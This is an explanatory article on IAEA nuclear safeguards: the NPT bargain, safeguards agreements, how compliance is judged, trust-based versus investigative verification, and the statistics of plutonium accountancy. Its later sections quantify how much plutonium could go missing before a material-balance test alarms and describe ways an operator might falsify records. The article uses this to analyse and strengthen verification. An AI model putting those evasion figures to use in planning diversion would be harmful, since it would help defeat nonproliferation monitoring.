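# Verification by Trust and Verification by Investigation: Nuclear Safeguards and Other Monitoring Regimes

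## What are nuclear safeguards, and who runs them?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material and plants for peaceful purposes and not for weapons. The agency, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system. Governments tell it what nuclear material they hold and where. Its inspectors then visit to take measurements and samples, and leave cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, stresses that the agency verifies independently and does not rely on a government's word.

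### Why reactor material can become bomb material

Article XX of the IAEA's Statute, as printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lists the materials that matter most: plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233. Isotopes are variants of an element that differ in weight. The nuclei of these isotopes split when a neutron strikes them, and each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a reactor this chain reaction is held steady for years, while in a weapon it runs out of control in about a millionth of a second. Reactors and weapons need the same isotopes but differ in the concentration, amount and arrangement of the material.

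Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Operators usually do this by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, where the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a chain.

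The same machines can serve either purpose, and the arithmetic is less reassuring than the gap between 4% and 90% suggests. If the waste stream still contains 0.3% uranium-235, the uranium needed per kilogram of product is

(product share − waste share) ÷ (feed share − waste share).

For 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, that gives (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kg of natural uranium. The same 218 kg would yield about 24 kg of reactor fuel at 4%. The operator discards about 194 kg of uranium to reach reactor grade, and only about 23 kg more to reach weapon grade. Roughly two-thirds of the separation effort goes into reaching reactor grade, so a state that already has a stock of reactor-grade uranium and a working enrichment plant has only about a third left to do.

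Plutonium, by contrast, hardly exists in nature. It forms in reactors, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium-239 within days. Every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, and a large power reactor makes 200 kg or more a year. The IAEA treats roughly 8 kg as enough for a state to make one explosive device. While the plutonium stays inside spent fuel, the intense radiation of the other reaction products makes it very hard to handle. In reprocessing, operators remove this obstacle by chopping up the fuel, dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. Some countries do this to use the plutonium as fresh fuel. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used separated plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

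An IAEA safeguards document of 1968, also in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, describes the two technologies as "closely coupled". Inspectors therefore concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which a state could readily make weapons. They do so under a rule in the standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA quotes in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In practice, these stages are enrichment, reprocessing, and the storage of highly enriched uranium (20% or more) or separated plutonium.

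### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most states accept these checks because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, they keep the right to develop nuclear energy and to share in the technology. States that already had nuclear weapons promise not to give them to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

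The right to nuclear energy depends on the promise not to build weapons. When the UN Security Council restated this right in a 2015 resolution on Iran, printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, it tied the right to conformity with Articles I and II of the treaty, which prohibit the spread of weapons. But the treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing. A state may lawfully build plants that bring it close to a bomb, provided that it stops there and lets inspectors confirm this. Much of the difficulty of safeguards arises because finding an enrichment plant does not show that a state has broken the treaty, so inspectors have to establish what the operators do with it.

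The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all parties alike to accept safeguards, except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only these five had done so. Safeguards on the other parties exist to detect the movement of material into weapons. The treaty does not forbid the five from moving material this way, so requiring them to accept the same checks would detect little. They have instead made "voluntary offers", in which each state lists some civil facilities and the IAEA selects a few of them for safeguards. The state may later withdraw material on the terms of its agreement. Many other governments resent this arrangement as discriminatory, especially because the promised disarmament has not happened. Its defenders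 usually reply that the treaty's drafters could not eliminate the five existing arsenals and settled for preventing a sixth.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having them. Safeguards in these countries cover only particular plants and materials, often because a foreign supplier insisted on safeguards for them.

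### The agreements that let inspectors in

The treaty creates the duty to accept safeguards, and a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA specifies what the state must do. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on INFCIRC/153, an IAEA document from the early 1970s, places all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities under safeguards. The state must keep accounts of that material, report them to the IAEA and let inspectors check them.

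An Additional Protocol, modelled on INFCIRC/540 of 1997, extends such an agreement by requiring the state to report more about its nuclear industry and research and to admit inspectors to more places. A state may decline one, but the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) calls Additional Protocols indispensable if the agency is to give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material.

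By the IAEA's count, 191 states had some form of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Three parties to the NPT without nuclear weapons had not yet brought into force the comprehensive agreement that the treaty requires. Somalia and Guinea brought theirs into force in 2026 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026), which on this count leaves one.

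These totals somewhat overstate the system's reach, because many of the states have almost nothing to inspect. In 1974 the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol, an annex to the comprehensive agreement that suspends most of its procedures for a state with little or no nuclear material. On 30 June 2025 it was in operation for 99 states, more than half of those with comprehensive agreements. The original text suspended both the state's duty to send an initial report on its material and the agency's right to carry out verification there. In effect, a government could say that it had nothing to inspect, and the agency would not check. In 2005 the agency's Board of Governors judged this a weakness and approved a stricter text. Thirteen of the 99 states still had the old version in mid-2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for such states.

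### The scale of the work

The IAEA reported that it applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024: 182 with comprehensive agreements, the five recognised weapon states, and India, Israel and Pakistan. It carried out more than 3,000 "in-field verification activities" at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. These activities include inspections, visits to check the design of a plant, and visits under the Additional Protocol, though people often quote the total as a number of inspections.

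The figures for 2025 are similar. According to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news site's account of the agency's latest annual Safeguards Statement, the IAEA again applied safeguards for 190 states, with nearly 3,000 activities at more than 1,400 places. The number of places rose, but the number of visits did not. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds figures for 2025 from a video that the agency showed in November 2026: nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The video gave the number of states as 191, which is probably the count of agreements in force. That count includes North Korea's agreement, although the IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009.

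Inspectors make nearly 3,000 visits a year to some 1,400 places, an average of about two each, though a large reprocessing plant may have inspectors present almost continuously while a university laboratory may go years without a visit. NEI Magazine, a trade journal of the nuclear industry, reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, which means fewer than 40 were at work worldwide on an average day. Much of the monitoring therefore has to be done with cameras and seals.

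### Who finds, who decides and who can compel

Three bodies share the work of judging a state, and news reports often run them together as "the UN".

The Secretariat is the agency's permanent staff, including its inspectors, and its job is to find facts. It is led by the Director General, whom the Board appoints for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. Rafael Grossi held the post when the conference opened in September 2026 (Global Issues, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026). The Statute, as reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, bars staff from taking instructions from any government or disclosing industrial secrets they learn on the job. Both rules matter for access, because a government that suspected inspectors of working for a rival would have good reason to keep them out.

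The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The General Conference elects 22 of them, and the outgoing Board designates the rest, chiefly for their advancement in nuclear technology. Each member has one vote, most decisions need only a simple majority, and nobody has a veto. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. In practice, the Secretariat describes what a state has failed to do and leaves the Board to decide whether to call it "non-compliance". Governments therefore vote on the technical evidence, but they also take other considerations into account.

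The Board's own penalties are mild, especially for a state that receives little help from the agency. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of material that the agency or its members supplied, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's privileges of membership.

Only the Security Council can go further, by issuing orders that bind every UN member and by imposing sanctions. Any of its five permanent members can veto such an order, and these are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

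Iran's case shows how these bodies act together. The Board asked the Director General for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, and he delivered it in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board voted that Iran was in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The United States' *U.S. Statement* (2025), made that November, described the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran as back in effect, a position that Iran, Russia and China reject. The Board then asked for reports on the resolutions as well as on the safeguards agreement, and the Director General now sends them to the Board and the Council in parallel, as in the IAEA's report (2026). Yet in June 2026, according to a Reuters dispatch in The Korea Times (2026), inspectors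 had still not been able to return to the bombed sites, although the Director General insisted that Iran could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances. Any power to compel Iran is legal, since none of the three bodies has a force that could get inspectors into a site.

Inspectors therefore depend on a state's consent, which it gives in general terms when it signs an agreement and must honour later when inspectors ask to enter a particular site. The Statute provides for access "at all times to all places and data", but only as far as is relevant to the arrangement in question, and the agency must respect states' sovereign rights. The plants that inspectors most need to see are also those that an honest government has most cause to protect, because they hold centrifuge designs worth a great deal to competitors, fuel for naval reactors, or material that thieves would want. This raises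 the question of what reason an outsider must give to enter a state's most sensitive plants.

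## What separates verification by trust from verification by investigation?

Verification by trust checks a party's own declaration, rather than taking it on faith, and it applies to all parties alike without needing any suspicion. For example, an inspector might visit an enrichment plant because the state, like others, signed an agreement to open such plants and a visit is due. Verification by investigation starts from a specific reason to think a declaration is false or incomplete, and tries to settle whether it is. The reason might be a satellite photograph of a building missing from the state's reports, or a dust sample containing uranium enriched further than the operator admits. These labels are used here for analysis and do not come from safeguards law or any particular author.

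Inspectors do not have to justify a routine visit. Under the IAEA's older approach, a document called the Safeguards Criteria listed what inspectors would do at each type of plant, and the operator could read it too, according to *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024). For an investigation, someone has to produce evidence, such as a photograph or a sample result. The state will probably dispute it, and other governments will want to know where it came from.

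The burden of proof also differs. In routine checking, the state must declare what it has, and the inspectors test the declaration. Bytchkov and Carlson describe this as helping the state to demonstrate that it keeps its commitments. In an investigation, the inspectors must first show that they have grounds for it. The state must then explain the discrepancy, which may mean accounting for a building it demolished ten years ago.

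Routine inspectors work with weights, chemical analyses, seals and camera records, and compare each with an entry in the accounting records. The measurements have errors, but inspectors can estimate how large they are. Investigators use any evidence relevant to the suspicion, including import records, scientific papers and defectors' accounts. They usually have no accounting entry to compare it with, so their conclusions depend much more on interpretation.

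A clean routine inspection means that the declared material is where the state said it was, but it gives little assurance about anything the state did not declare. A clean investigation means that inspectors looked for a particular thing in particular places and did not find it. Neither proves that the state is hiding nothing. Allan Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1985, makes the general point that evidence can prove a violation but never total compliance.

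A state that refuses a routine inspection breaches its obligations whether or not it is hiding anything, so nobody has to work out its motives. A refusal to admit investigators is harder to interpret. Krass took it as axiomatic that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory, so a guilty government can be expected to refuse or stall. But an innocent government may also refuse, to protect a military secret or because it thinks an enemy fabricated the evidence.

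### The ground for access and the object of the search

Inspectors may check declared material or look for undeclared material, and they may do either as a matter of routine or because they suspect something. The table gives one safeguards measure for each combination, although the IAEA does not classify its measures this way.

| Ground for access | Checking what the state declared | Looking for what it did not declare |
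|---|---|---|
| All parties to the agreement owe it | Routine inspection of a declared plant | Complementary access to a building on a nuclear site, without any suspicion |
| A specific suspicion prompts it | Special inspection of a declared plant with an unexplained gap in its accounts | Special inspection of an undeclared place to which outside information points |

Whether a visit counts as verification by trust or by investigation depends only on the reason for access. The IAEA may seek a special inspection, beyond the routine ones, when the information it has is not enough. Complementary access, under the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors visit places beyond those open to routine inspection. They may use it to confirm that nothing undeclared is going on in a building, and at a nuclear site they need not suspect that anything is. Complementary access without suspicion therefore belongs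 with verification by trust, even though inspectors are checking for undeclared material.

The two kinds of verification overlap. Bytchkov and Carlson list three technical objectives for inspectors in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to verify that the state has accounted for its declared material, to detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and to detect undeclared material and activities anywhere in the state. The second objective covers an operator who runs unreported uranium through a declared enrichment plant, which a routine inspector may well notice.

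Until 1991, by the same account, the IAEA worked almost entirely in the top left cell. The agency had neither the experience nor the means to check whether a declaration was complete, although the standard agreement had always covered undeclared material.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the object of the search matters so much. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a state has a hidden weapons programme at 5% before any inspection. (All the figures here are invented for illustration.) After a clean result, the chance becomes

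(prior × chance of a clean result with a programme) ÷ (overall chance of a clean result).

Suppose first that the programme, if it exists, uses its own uranium in its own secret plants. The declared sites will then pass inspection whether or not the programme exists. The analyst's estimate after a clean inspection is (0.05 × 1) ÷ 1, which is still 5%. A hundred more clean inspections of the same sites would not change it.

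Now suppose that inspectors search the country at large, using a method that would find such a programme 60% of the time. A clean result has a 40% chance if the programme exists and, on the generous assumption that the search never raises a false alarm, a 100% chance if it does not. After a clean result, the probability that the programme exists is (0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 1), or 0.02 ÷ 0.97, which is about 2%. A second, independent clean search would bring it below 1%. If both searches relied on the same satellite images, the second would add much less, because it would be likely to miss the same things.

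Visits to declared plants are still useful because they close off what would otherwise be the easiest route to a bomb, taking material from an existing plant. A government that wants a bomb and knows inspectors are measuring its declared stocks must build a second, secret supply chain, which costs more and gives others more chances to notice. Without routine inspection, the analyst's starting estimate would have had to be well above 5%.

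The assumption about false alarms matters. If 50 of 1,000 states like this one have a programme, the search finds 30 of them. If it also finds something suspicious in one in ten of the other 950, it raises 95 false alarms, and about three-quarters of all its alarms concern states without a programme.

The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. A hostile neighbour who began at 50% would still put the chance at about 29% after the same clean search with no false alarms. Both observers have revised their estimates correctly, but the neighbour may want another search even though the other observer considers the matter nearly closed.

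### Deterrence and reassurance

Krass gave verification two purposes. It should deter violations by posing a credible threat of discovery, and it should build confidence in a treaty by showing that the parties comply. These overlap, because a government that expects inspectors to catch cheats has less reason to cheat and less reason to fear that others will. But they can conflict. A system that puts too much weight on catching every violation collects more ambiguities than anyone can resolve, and the resulting suspicion destroys confidence. If the system puts too much weight on reassurance, the parties grow complacent, and some will be tempted to test the treaty's limits.

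Routine checking contributes more to reassurance and investigation more to deterrence, although each does some of both. For example, the prospect of a routine inspection can deter a state from diverting plutonium from a declared store, and an investigation that finds nothing can dispel a damaging rumour about a state.

Krass knew of no formula for the right balance and thought a change in the political climate could upset any balance governments struck. His example was SALT, the American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s on long-range nuclear weapons. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported excellent compliance, but the Reagan administration emphatically rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

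SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the same book, describes an experiment in which student supervisors each oversaw two workers but could watch only one of them closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors later had to choose whom to watch more closely, nearly all of them treated the worker they had not been watching as the more trustworthy. They apparently suspected that the other had worked only because someone was looking. If governments reason the same way, years of clean inspections may do little to make others trust the inspected state. The analogy is loose, since treaty parties can often inspect each other and have far more information than a supervisor in a laboratory, but it still poses a problem for anyone who expects inspection alone to produce trust. Krass thought that the process could start only with some willingness to be reassured,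 which had to come from a sense of shared danger.

His practical advice favoured verification by trust. He thought governments had greatly overrated on-site inspection, and that its most promising use was the routine monitoring of declared facilities. He called a state's willingness to declare such facilities and admit inspectors an excellent sign that it meant to comply. Six years later, Iraq turned out not to fit that view. It had declared plants and admitted inspectors, but had also built what Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) describes as an entire parallel fuel cycle close to the inspected sites.

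### From accountants to detectives

The discovery in Iraq changed the inspectors' work. Weichselbraun (2020), an anthropologist who did much of her fieldwork in the IAEA section that trains inspectors, describes this in *From Accountants to Detectives* as a change in how inspectors know things. Inspectors working as accountants check whether the quantities in a plant match its books, while those working as detectives identify the routes by which a state could make a weapon, including routes through undeclared plants, and then look for traces of them.

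In a summary of her research for the blog CaMP Anthropology, she explains that the accounting continues, but as one part of a larger assessment. The assessment also needs analysts who read the relevant languages and gather data on a country's industry and science. She writes that member states have viewed these analysts' contribution with deep suspicion.

In her dissertation, *Constituting the International Nuclear Order* (2016), Weichselbraun argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency's effectiveness depends on its judgments appearing to be free of politics. Two laboratories can weigh the same sample and compare results, but there is no comparable test for an opinion about what a government might be planning. In an interview with Andrea Ballesteros, she compared this new kind of analysis to the work of national intelligence services and said the similarity was one of the main reasons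 it was controversial.

She also told Ballesteros that the detective work is hard to limit. The IAEA chose to examine only plausible paths to a weapon, because there would be too many possible ones. Even that list tends to grow, especially for a state with a large nuclear industry. It may also omit the path a state actually takes, since some governments that secretly sought weapons chose technologies the agency had dismissed as outdated or inefficient. Inspectors therefore give priority to the paths that lead most quickly to usable material.

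Secrecy adds to the discontent. States could read the Safeguards Criteria, but the IAEA does not show them the plans it now draws up for each country, and Bytchkov and Carlson report that some regard this as a lack of transparency. One defence is that a state intending to cheat could use its plan to work out where to hide things, but this would not reassure an honest government that wonders why it receives more visits than its neighbour.

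IAEA staff now do detective work even on countries that nobody suspects of anything, where their access still depends only on the agreement. The change from accounting to detection is therefore not the same as the change from trust to investigation.

### Why demands for transparency have no natural end

Weichselbraun's later article *How Will I Know?* (2024) argues that no amount of openness can finally settle whether a nuclear programme is peaceful. The same centrifuges can serve peaceful or military purposes, so inspectors look for further signs, but these need interpretation too. Somebody has to explain what the grey squares in a satellite photograph are. A broken seal shows that someone opened a container, but governments may still disagree about whether the state was making a threat, bluffing or, as Iran maintained in 2005, responding to a broken promise. Each answer raises new questions,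 and what a state has not yet shown begins to look like something it is hiding. Weichselbraun draws on the sociologists Vincent August and Fran Osrecki, who conclude that the demand for openness ends only when the people making it accept limited information and trust the other side.

Her argument is strongest when the question is whether a country is hiding anything at all, because there is always one more place to look. It is weaker for questions about declared material. By the end of a visit, inspectors can settle whether a store still holds the plutonium listed in its books, within the error of their instruments. Governments can also agree in advance on when to stop looking. Krass defended a standard of being able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, which tolerates a good deal of uncertainty because that uncertainty would not change anyone's security. Choosing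 such a threshold is a political decision, though, and a government that has lost confidence in the other side can always ask to reopen it.

### Three meanings of trust

Much of the argument about trust and verification is confused because "trust" can mean three things. The first is the belief that another state's declaration is true. The second is the belief that the inspectorate's staff are competent and do not work for a rival. The third is the confidence that builds as years of inspections turn up nothing wrong.

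When Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" in December 1987, he was talking about trusting the other side's word. He was at the signing of the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Barack Obama meant the same kind of trust when he announced the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and said it was "not built on trust, but on verification". He was denying that he relied on Iran's declarations, but he still had to rely on the IAEA to do the verifying. Weichselbraun quotes the political scientist Ariane Tabatabai, who explained at a panel discussion that Iran saw the agency as an agent of the West and did not trust it. At the same discussion, Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official, hoped that fifteen years of intrusive inspections would provide a better basis for trust, meaning trust that results from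 checking.

In *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, Alecsandru (2020) takes a distinction between confidence and trust from Wyn Bowen and colleagues. Confidence is an informed judgment from evidence, while trust concerns the other side's intentions where evidence is missing or ambiguous. In these terms, the search in the example above gave the analyst confidence by lowering the figure from 5% to 2%, and acting as though the remaining 2% were zero would be trust.

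### Does all verification imply distrust?

"Verification by trust" may seem a contradiction, because people do not check up on those they trust. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, identify this as the dominant American view during the Cold War, when Washington demanded intrusive inspection because it thought Moscow would cheat. Krass sharpened the objection by describing tax audits and airport searches as institutionalised distrust, which citizens put up with because they accept the officials' authority or have no choice. Sovereign states, however, are supposed to be equals and may take the same treatment as an insult.

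The objection is right about the system as a whole, since nobody would pay for safeguards if it were certain that no state would ever cheat. Bytchkov and Carlson note that even the old accountancy allowed for secret plants, since inspectors timed their visits by how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a form usable in a weapon. But an individual visit need not express distrust of the state that receives it. Airport staff who search every passenger accuse none of them, but a passenger they pull out of the queue after a tip-off knows that someone suspects him in particular. Inspections that all parties must accept are like the general search, and an honest state has reason to want them because it has few other ways to show its neighbours that it is keeping its promise.

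Wheeler and colleagues argue that intrusive inspection depends on existing trust. A government that lets in foreign inspectors puts its secrets and its leaders at risk, and will do so only if it expects the other side not to take advantage. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted on-site inspections in 1986, during a conference on military transparency in Stockholm, although the General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB opposed them. The chief of the General Staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason" for favouring them. A year later Gorbachev accepted inspections of missile factories and stores under the INF Treaty. By then, according to Wheeler and colleagues, he had come to see Reagan as a trustworthy partner.

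This single case relies heavily on participants' recollections. The Soviet economy was also failing, which gave Gorbachev other reasons to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped make the concessions possible, but argue that his most likely rivals for the leadership would probably have chosen confrontation under the same pressure. They also concede that trust between the two leaders did not remove the need for strict inspection, because officials on both sides remained deeply suspicious. The case still shows that a government can accept intrusive checks because its trust in the other side has grown.

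The comparison with the airport queue holds only if inspectors treat similar countries alike. The five recognised weapon states choose which of their plants to offer for inspection, and the IAEA's plans now differ from country to country. A government inspected more closely than a similar neighbour may reasonably ask whether the inspections are still routine.

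## How does the IAEA check what a state has declared?

The IAEA's routine checks start from the state's own declarations, which the agency describes in a guide for governments as the basis of its verification work. Following one plant through a year shows how much inspectors can learn from them. Suppose a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has a reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for 1,000 bombs at 8 kg each. The plant's operator would have to follow the rules of INFCIRC/153, the model for such agreements, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints.

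### Drawings, books and reports

The state has to describe the plant well before any nuclear material arrives. Under current practice, as set out in the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), it sends preliminary information as soon as it decides to build and adds detail as the project advances. The drawings show the layout, the route the material will take and the places where the operator will measure it. Inspectors visit during construction to compare the drawings with the actual pipes. They have to do this before the plant starts up, because radiation then keeps everyone out of the main process cells. If they missed a pipe that bypassed the measuring tank, they could not trust any of the later figures.

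The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas, drawn so that the operator can measure everything that crosses each boundary and, from time to time, everything inside. For each area, the operator records every receipt, shipment and measurement, down to the gram of plutonium, and the state must keep the records for at least five years. The state reports changes to Vienna within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. If it has reason to think that more material than an agreed limit has gone missing, it must report that without delay.

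These reports commit the state to figures that inspectors can compare with the plant's own ledgers. The agency also matches each reported shipment with the receipt reported at the other end, which may be in another country. An operator who reports a false shipment to explain missing plutonium therefore needs the supposed recipient to report a false receipt.

### How much, and how soon

Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The objective covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show where missing plutonium went.

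A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive. "In time" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. In estimating that time, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the factories it needs and practised with harmless substitutes.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal bomb parts |
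|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA uses these times to set timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should notice if a significant quantity disappears. These goals determine how often inspectors visit. Traditionally, inspectors have checked separated plutonium about once a month, spent fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year.

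Both the significant quantities and the timeliness standard have critics. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg for plutonium. NRDC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* adds that one significant quantity of uranium enriched to about 20% would, after further enrichment, yield three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. On timeliness, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) reported in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* that many member states had come to care more about assurance that nobody was diverting material than about deterring diversion through early detection. Those states therefore had less reason to pay for frequent visits.

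### Counting the stock

About once a year the operator stops the plant, flushes as much plutonium as possible out of the pipes and into containers, and measures and lists everything. Inspectors arrive at the same time. They choose items to check at random after taking the operator's list, so the operator cannot prepare those items in advance.

They do not need to check everything. If a store holds N similar containers, and a thief would have to empty D of them to collect a significant quantity, the number to check is approximately

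n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency is willing to accept. Take 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four to get 8 kg. For a 95% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must check 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)), or 106 cans. A quick radiation reading is enough to tell a full can from an empty one.

A thief could instead take 40 g from every can. Measuring any one can would then reveal the theft, but only if the instrument were precise enough to detect that 2% was missing. Inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many items with laboratory analysis of a few. They also watch the operator take samples and calibrate instruments, since a badly set scale would give both the operator and the inspectors wrong readings.

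### Material unaccounted for

With the closing stock measured, the operator can balance the books for the year:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

Suppose the plant began with 500 kg of plutonium, received 8,000 kg in spent fuel, shipped 7,900 kg and ended with 560 kg. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560, or 40 kg. That is five significant quantities, but it is an unremarkable result because some plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes, some leaves in waste that is hard to measure, and every measurement has an error. In other years the figure might well be negative, meaning that the plant appears to have gained plutonium. At a reactor, where people can count the fuel assemblies, the figure should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation.

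An operator who wanted to steal plutonium could keep accurate records and hope that the loss would pass for measurement error. Within the accounts, only a statistical test of the balance could detect this. The operator could instead overstate the closing stock so that the books balance perfectly. The test would then find nothing, but the inspectors' own measurements might reveal a can that holds less than its label shows. The operator could also overstate the amount of plutonium discarded in waste, which works only if nobody checks the waste.

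### What the test can and cannot find

The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its material balance, a figure based on operating experience in the 1970s. For 8 tonnes of plutonium, the standard error is 80 kg. If nothing has gone missing, the material unaccounted for will fall within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three.

The agency has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. If it tests only for losses and accepts a false alarm in 5% of years when no material is missing, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. A loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or 263 kg in total, which is 33 significant quantities. In practice the agency typically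 accepts a false alarm rate of only 1%, which raises the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

If a thief took one significant quantity, the test would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if he took nothing. Even if better instruments halved the uncertainty, the detectable loss would still be 132 kg.

A state still could not safely take 263 kg. Taking even 80 kg would carry a risk of about one in four of setting off an alarm, and the state could not know beforehand which way that year's errors would fall. An alarm also puts the burden on the state, because under INFCIRC/153 the Board of Governors does not have to prove a theft. It may act on a finding that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. But in a plant of this size, accounting alone cannot detect with any confidence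 the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb, or even for ten.

### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is to calculate the material balance monthly instead of yearly. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% measurement error is 6.7 kg. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year to no more than 5%, the agency must accept a smaller chance each month, but it can then detect a loss of about 29 kg in a single month with 95% confidence. That is between three and four significant quantities, compared with 33 for a yearly balance.

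The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a monthly count adds no errors of its own. An operator cannot flush the pipes every month without losing much of the plant's output. Under near real time accountancy, the operator instead estimates the plutonium still inside the equipment and gives the agency continually updated figures.

A slow theft is also harder to detect than a quick one. If the thief spreads it evenly over twelve months, the agency has to add the monthly balances together. Random measurement errors partly cancel from month to month, so a yearly loss of about 76 kg becomes detectable. An error from a badly calibrated tank repeats every month and does not cancel, however often the operator measures. If all the error were of this kind, the smallest detectable loss would go back up to 263 kg.

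In process monitoring, instruments record measurements such as the level and density of the liquid in each tank, and inspectors look for movements that do not match the operation the plant declared. If a tank empties at three in the morning and no transfer was logged, inspectors have reason to ask why, even if the yearly balance looks perfect. Similarly, at some research reactors the agency measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate the reactor's true power and tell whether it has been used to make undeclared plutonium. These methods give inspectors a reason to investigate, but they do not measure how much plutonium is missing.

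Seals save inspectors from measuring the same material twice. A seal is a tag that joins a container's lid to its body, so that opening the container leaves evidence. The simpler kind has unique markings that inspectors compare with their records. The electronic kind monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs the time of every opening. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a can of plutonium, they can count it as an item on later visits, provided they also examine the can, since a thief could cut through the back without touching the seal.

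Cameras record when no inspector is present, and in some countries they send encrypted pictures directly to Vienna. Radiation detectors at the few openings in the plant's thick walls can show whether plutonium has passed through. A thief who evaded the statistical checks would still have to get the material out of the building past these devices. Where re-measuring the material would be very difficult, the agency normally uses two independent devices in case one fails.

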